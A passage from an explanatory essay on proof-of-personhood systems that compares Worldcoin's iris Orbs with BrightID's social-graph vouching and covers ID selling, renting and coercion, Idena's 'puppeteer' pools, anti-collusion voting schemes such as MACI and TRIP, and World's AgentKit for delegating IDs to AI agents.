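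Birchall describes the European restrictions as temporary, and in June 2026 found Orbs in shopping centres and on high streets in cities across Europe, including in Germany, which had ordered the project to delete biometric data.

### The case for vouching

A social graph has no Orb to hack or confiscate. Buterin largely agreed with its supporters about its other advantages too. It collects no biometric data, and its designers don't have to keep improving a scanner to detect fake bodies. It can also give each person a score instead of a yes or no. Someone wrongly rejected by an iris scanner could lose their whole basic income, while someone with few contacts in a social graph might lose only part of it.

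The links between people can also limit the number of fakes. An attacker can easily create 10,000 accounts that vouch for one another, but still has to persuade real people to vouch for some of them. Suppose trust spreads from members known to be honest, each link carries at most one unit, and an account needs half a unit to pass. If the attacker fools five real people into vouching once each, at most five units of trust reach the fakes, so no more than ten can pass.

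Buterin had four objections to social graphs. Newcomers need to know a member, so getting started is hard, and whole regions may be left out if nobody there joins early. The graph can leak people's relationships, which may be more dangerous than leaking an iris code, and those relationships are harder to hide because the system must analyse the whole graph. Rich and well-connected people could collect several IDs, using the same flexibility that lets an activist keep a pseudonym. Finally, most people are too lazy to keep reporting who is real, so the system might come to rely on official documents and end up copying governments' lists of citizens.

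### Stallard's reply

Adam Stallard, the founder of BrightID, answered Buterin's essay quotation by quotation. He had already run into the laziness problem, because most BrightID users wanted to be verified for some app and had no interest in verifying anyone else. His solution was Aura, a method then in testing that leaves verification to a small group of committed participants. "Players" verify ordinary users, "trainers" help good players gain more power to verify, and "managers" can remove that power from a whole region of the graph if they detect an attack.

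This also reduces computation. BrightID was originally designed for everyone to take part in verification, so its algorithm might eventually have had to analyse ten billion accounts. If 1% of users took part in Aura and 1% of those were managers, it would need to analyse only a million.

Aura also lets users recover a lost ID by going back to the player who verified them, who cancels the old ID and approves a new one. The new ID works in each app once that app's current verifications expire. Stallard asked what Worldcoin users could do if a thief copied their irises. If a new scan always cancelled the old ID, the thief could cancel the owner's ID repeatedly. If it didn't, someone would have to run an "iris court" to decide between the owner and the thief.

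His boldest claim was that any decentralized system that held the people who run Orbs accountable would amount to Aura, and probably wouldn't need biometrics any more. The comparison with Aura is fair, since Buterin wanted the community to judge which Orbs to trust, much as Aura's managers judge verifiers.

But Stallard's conclusion about biometrics doesn't follow. Holding verifiers accountable can remove dishonest ones, but two honest verifiers on different continents might each approve the same woman without knowing about each other. Comparing her irises with the whole registry would catch her. Stallard wanted to build a tool that would let verifiers check whether they had linked the same phone number or other personal details to different IDs, without revealing those details to anyone who didn't already know them. He hadn't built it yet, and phone numbers would be a weaker check than irises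 because it is much easier to get a second number.

Stallard conceded that getting started was "BrightID's main challenge". He didn't think it would be hard to have Aura players around the world, but he gave no figures and acknowledged that BrightID had little funding. He also accepted that BrightID as a whole isn't anonymous, because an authority that seized someone's phone might judge them by their connections. He didn't directly answer the objection about well-connected people. Aura partly addresses it, since players may ask newcomers to connect to people they know, which makes a second ID easier to spot.

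### Seeding a social graph with biometric IDs

Buterin proposed using biometrics to supply a social graph's first members. A graph that starts with a few hundred people close to its founders will either miss large parts of the world or admit communities where its members can't spot fraud. He wrote that starting instead with tens of millions of biometric ID holders "could actually work".

A newcomer's chance of knowing one of the first members depends on how many there are. For a rough estimate, suppose everyone knows 150 people and the first members are spread evenly over a world of eight billion. With 300 first members, only about one newcomer in 180,000 would know any of them. With 18 million, more than a quarter would, and with 80 million, nearly four in five. In reality, members would cluster around Orbs, and people in countries without Orbs would have little chance of knowing a member.

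The graph would also inherit any fakes among its first members. A million undetected fakes could vouch for more, and cancelling the IDs from a bad Orb would mean rechecking everyone those IDs had admitted. Stallard mentioned electronic passports as another possible starting point. Many more people already have one, but using passports would restore the dependence on governments that Buterin wanted to avoid.

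World has nearly 18 million IDs, which is not quite the scale Buterin had in mind. According to EconoTimes, its app now manages three types of proof. That brings it closer to his later idea of accepting several kinds of ID than to this hybrid, in which people with biometric IDs would vouch for people without them.

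## Security: fake people, sold and rented IDs, and coercion

An attacker who wants many IDs can fake people or pay real ones to sign up. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin concluded from talks with the Worldcoin and Proof of Humanity teams that neither project yet faced significant deepfake attacks, because it was easier to pay low-wage workers a very small sum to sign up on an attacker's behalf. The security row of his table, however, rates only how well each approach keeps out fake people.

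### Faces, bodies and puzzles

Buterin considered a purpose-built device harder to fool than an ordinary phone, and a phone harder to fool than software that judges submitted pictures and videos. An Orb examines many features of the person in front of it. Proof of Humanity's videos are in the weakest group, because an attacker can generate a video file without filming anyone.

Buterin thought someone would probably 3D-print something that fools an Orb one day. Defending against this conflicts with his demand for open code. If the detection model is public, attackers can test fakes on their own copy until one passes. If it is secret, outsiders can't tell whether its maker trained a backdoor into it. He hoped zero-knowledge proofs about machine learning might help, since an operator could prove it ran a particular model without publishing it. But that alone wouldn't show the model has no backdoor.

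Buterin worried more about checks on ordinary phones and computers. In July 2023 he wrote that they "may only work for another 1-2 years", without saying what would count as failure. Companies were still using such checks after that period. In October 2026 World launched tools for banks that include liveness checks, which test whether a live person is present, according to Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. Continued use doesn't prove that the checks are secure, and Buterin's forecast is more plausible for open registries than for banks that already have a customer's picture. To fool such a bank, an attacker has to imitate that particular customer. An open registry like Proof of Humanity has to accept faces it has never seen, so an attacker can invent any face and get another ID with each new one.

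Real people can also get past a face check by changing how they look. In *BioBind*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested a check for repeat enrolments on a database of faces, and people who had altered their appearance evaded it in 1.8% of attempts. At that rate, someone who could keep trying would need about 56 attempts on average to get a second ID. Limiting attempts is difficult because the system can't count a person's attempts until it recognizes them. Wang and colleagues rely on staff at the enrolment station to limit attempts.

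Idena used picture puzzles, called FLIPs, to keep bots out. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that bots failed to create fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022. In August 2022 Idena added noise to the pictures to make them harder for AI to recognize. The study's data end before ChatGPT's release, so they are not evidence that the puzzles would stop the AI models of 2026. By May 2022 Idena was already in crisis for reasons unrelated to bots.

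### Selling an ID

Worldcoin didn't check whose key was in the QR code, so Buterin expected that most people, having never heard of proof of personhood, would hold up someone else's code and scan their eyes for $30. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports from May 2023 that sellers on Chinese social media were already offering credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya.

Buterin's remedy was to let people re-register, which cancels their earlier ID. Suppose Grace sells her ID for $30. A new ID would bring her $60 in tokens over the next year, and a trip to the nearest Orb costs her $10 in fares and lost wages. She gains $50 by re-registering, and the buyer loses the ID. A buyer who foresees this won't pay $30. But Grace won't re-register if the trip costs $80, or if nobody has told her about the tokens and she thinks the ID is worthless.

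Re-registration therefore works only if people know what they have sold and can easily reach an Orb, as Buterin acknowledged. It deters sales least in poor places far from any Orb, where $30 is also most tempting.

World has let people re-register since version 2.0. According to Worldcoin's *World ID Reset*, the user visits an Orb again and gets a new ID, and the old one stops working. A user can do this at most once every 14 days. Version 4.0 also lets users replace their keys and recover their accounts, according to Mobile ID World. Replacing a key is less useful against a sale than re-registering, because a buyer who controls the account could presumably replace the key too, but only the seller has the eyes the Orb needs to scan.

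Resets create a new problem because each application treats the new ID as a new user. In a 30-day poll that accepts newly issued IDs, one person could vote four times by voting once, resetting on days 1, 15 and 29, and voting again after each reset. Worldcoin advises applications to require a fresh proof at regular intervals. If a social network did so every 30 days, a user might keep a second verified badge until the next check. That is tolerable for a badge, but extra votes can't be removed from a poll after its result is announced.

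### Renting one

Re-registration doesn't help if someone rents out an ID for an hour, because the renter will have finished using it before the holder could cancel it. Buterin saw little harm in this for a basic income, since the right to collect one day's payment would rent for about the value of that payment. A vote is different because it may be worth far more to the buyer than to the seller.

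One defence is a voting system called MACI, short for Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure. Voters send encrypted messages to an operator, who counts the votes and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the count is correct. A message can contain a vote, or it can replace the voter's key. Suppose a briber pays Grace to vote for a new stadium. She first sends a message that replaces her key. Then she votes for the stadium with the old key while the briber watches, and the operator ignores that vote. Later she votes against the stadium with the new key. The briber sees only encrypted messages, so he can't tell whether he got what he paid for, and he has little reason to pay. (The operator can read the votes, so voters have to trust that it isn't working with the briber.)

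This fails if the briber has held the key since enrolment, because he can replace it before Grace acts. She then has no key to undo his vote.

Buterin's first remedy is to run whole applications, including the step that handles re-registration, inside a multi-party computation. Each person would have a separate internal account that nobody outside could link to their ID. If someone who had sold an ID to a briber later enrolled again, the briber's account would stop counting without his knowledge. The second remedy is to have four randomly chosen local participants register each newcomer together, so that no briber can interfere during registration. This depends on how many of the locals a briber controls. If he controls 40% of them, all four will be his people only about 3% of the time, but at least one will be 87% of the time. Buterin thought social graphs might do better here, because they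 produce this kind of local registration as a by-product.

### How puppeteers took over much of Idena

A single group could realistically come to control a large share of a network's members. Idena discouraged outright sales of accounts. It locked 20% of each account's rewards as a stake, and withdrawing the stake destroyed the ID, so a seller could take the money and leave the buyer with nothing. The buyer also needed a human to solve new puzzles every one to three weeks.

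Operators responded by buying people's time instead. An operator, whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call a "puppeteer", would set up an account, keep its key and pay someone to take the test each round. Some of these workers used modified software that hid the key, so they couldn't withdraw the stake, which they didn't know about. The repeated tests were meant to discourage buyers, but the regular pay gave workers a reason to come back.

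Small sums were enough to make this worthwhile. An account earned roughly $2 to $14 a round for about half an hour's work. According to the study, the median hourly wage was $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, two countries where puppeteers operated. A puppeteer could pay a Russian worker about $1.10 for the half hour and keep the rest. One puppeteer told the Idena team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take part for pay in local currency.

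In March 2021 Idena tried to bring these pools into the open by letting accounts join one officially. A pool no longer had to run separate software for every account, but it got only one vote. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. This was the position the following month:

| Group | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
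| All pools with more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |
| The 23 operators of the largest pools | at least about 40% | about 48% | – |
| The three biggest of those operators | about 19% | about 24% | – |

The rows overlap because the 23 operators' accounts belong to the larger pools. To find these operators, Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. In every pool, accounts acted at the same moment or in quick succession and sent their earnings to the operator, which suggested that the operator held their keys. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same owner, so the 31 pools had 23 operators.

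The evidence that operators held the keys is strong, but the claim that they exploited uninformed people relies more on inference. Someone might knowingly hand over a key to avoid managing it. The study argues against this, noting that nobody advertised such a service or complained about one, and that the Russian and Indonesian operators, who had about 14% of accounts, said they paid people to take the test. The 40% figure may be too low, since the authors did not examine 84 pools with between 15 and 100 accounts.

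Mikhail Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Paula Berman hold its token. Puja Ohlhaver holds none and received no payment for the paper. Nikulin's position gave the study access to operators' private messages, but he also has an interest in the findings that the puzzles worked and that Idena's later redesign was necessary. The figures on accounts and rewards come from a public blockchain, so others can check them.

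The study undermines Buterin's expectation that people would cancel a sale once they understood what their ID was worth. From December 2020 Idena put watermarks on the puzzles to alert workers, but the pools kept growing. Some people couldn't read the warnings or had no reason to care, and operators could replace anyone who cared. The study gives more support to his case for protecting votes. Idena's rule of one vote per pool kept the puppeteers from controlling decisions, even though the 23 largest controlled almost half of the rewards. But the rule worked only because the puppeteers preferred lower operating costs to more votes. If votes had been worth more, they could have kept their pools hidden to get more of them.

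In 2023, buying a World ID was easier than running an Idena operation, because the buyer needed the person only once, for the iris scan at an Orb. Resets now give that person more power than an Idena worker had. Someone who has never seen the key to their World ID can still cancel it with another iris scan, whereas an Idena worker without the key had to start a new account and spend several rounds qualifying. To keep control of a World ID, the buyer would have to keep the person unaware of resets, keep them away from Orbs or keep paying them.

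Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that Worldcoin's trade in IDs may be an early stage that leads to puppeteering, since Idena's puppeteers took over only after outright sales were no longer profitable. They didn't measure puppeteering in Worldcoin, so this is a plausible prediction from one small network. Outsiders would also find puppeteering harder to detect there. The study found Idena's pools by following accounts through public transactions, but World's zero-knowledge proofs hide which ID did what. Tokens flowing into a common wallet might still reveal a puppeteer.

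### When the buyer is a government

A government could take control of people's IDs without paying for them. Buterin imagined one hiding an Orb in a passport-control booth, scanning everyone who entered and registering their eyes under its own keys. It could re-register people at routine checkpoints to cancel any ID they had obtained for themselves. World's 14-day limit on resets could make this worse, because a victim of a forced reset couldn't reclaim the ID for two weeks. Private buyers might also threaten to hurt sellers who cancel the IDs they sold.

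Buterin thought such abuse would be hard to prevent but possible to expose. A system could require people to speak a set phrase when they enrol, as Proof of Humanity does. This would make secret scanning much harder, and the phrase could include a statement that they know they have the right to enrol again. The community could then disable devices that had registered people by force. To stop applications from tying someone's current ID to later ones, the phone could lock the key in protected hardware and release only zero-knowledge proofs. A government could get around that by requiring its own app, but people would notice. These measures would not help someone who can't safely leave the country to find an independent Orb.

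*Coercion-Resistant E-voting and Proof of Personhood* (Merino and Ford, 2025) presents TRIP, a registration method that gives people fake credentials they can hand over under coercion. A participant shows up in person, for example at one of Ford's pseudonym parties, and receives a single-use ticket. She takes it into a supervised privacy booth, where a kiosk prints one real credential and as many fakes as she wants. She knows which one is real from the order in which the kiosk prints the codes, but she can't prove it to anyone afterwards. Votes cast with a fake credential appear to work, but the system discards them in the count without revealing whose they were.

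This method handles the case that defeats MACI, because the briber isn't in the booth when the participant receives her key. It also makes buying credentials risky, since the seller may hand over a fake. In a user study, 96% of participants understood how to use fake credentials and 53% said they would create one in real life. If half of all sellers handed over fakes, a purchased vote would be worth half as much on average.

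TRIP would help less in Buterin's border case. Merino and Ford state that people who aren't being coerced need not trust the kiosk. This implies that coerced people must trust it, but a hostile government could run the kiosk itself. The method also suits votes better than a basic income. A secret count can hide that a vote was worthless, but a buyer will soon notice if a credential pays no tokens.

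### A person at every login, or an AI agent

A system can also make a stolen or purchased key useless by requiring a biometric check of the owner each time someone uses it. In Wang and colleagues' design, a certified device captures the user's face at every login and ties the capture to a one-time challenge. The user's phone or computer then proves in zero knowledge that the face matches the one captured at enrolment. Wang and colleagues have built a prototype but have not yet integrated the full system.

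World has considered similar checks. An earlier white paper, republished in World DAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale*, proposed that the phone compare a selfie with the picture taken by the Orb. But the person holding the phone might tamper with its software or camera feed. In a more recent World draft, which Wang and colleagues discuss, a protected part of a cloud server does the comparison instead, so the image of the face has to leave the user's device.

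Checks like these could stop one-off sales but not renting. Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker can bring people under his control to the device, and an operator could pay those people for each login, as Idena's puppeteers paid for each test. Renting would cost him more, though. Buying a thousand IDs at $30 each would cost $30,000 once, while paying their owners $1 each for a weekly login would cost $52,000 a year.

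With AI agents, World has moved in the opposite direction. In March 2026 it launched AgentKit, a toolkit that lets verified people delegate their World ID to AI agents (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). According to Browserbase, an owner verified at an Orb registers the agent's cryptocurrency wallet once in a public record that links wallets to verified humans. The agent can then sign requests to websites itself. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains that two agents belonging to the same person share one allowance of free uses, so running more agents doesn't increase it.

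Letting software act with a person's ID is compatible with Buterin's definition, which requires a different human to control each key but doesn't require that human to do the typing. A website can then conclude from a valid proof only that some verified human authorized the software, not that a human is at the keyboard. That may be enough for limiting free trials or ticket purchases, but people in a discussion forum may care whether they are talking to a person, and the proof doesn't establish that.

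The product chief of Tools for Humanity compared delegation to granting power of attorney, according to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity's AgentKit verifies humans in AI commerce*. The comparison holds if the owner understands the arrangement and can end it. Many of Idena's workers didn't know what they had given away. A puppeteer could pay 500 people to register 500 wallets that he controls, and the limit of one allowance per person wouldn't stop him, because each agent's wallet would be registered to a different real person. On Idena he had to pay them again every round. With AgentKit he might have to pay them only once, unless they went back to an Orb to cancel their IDs or websites required a new face check.
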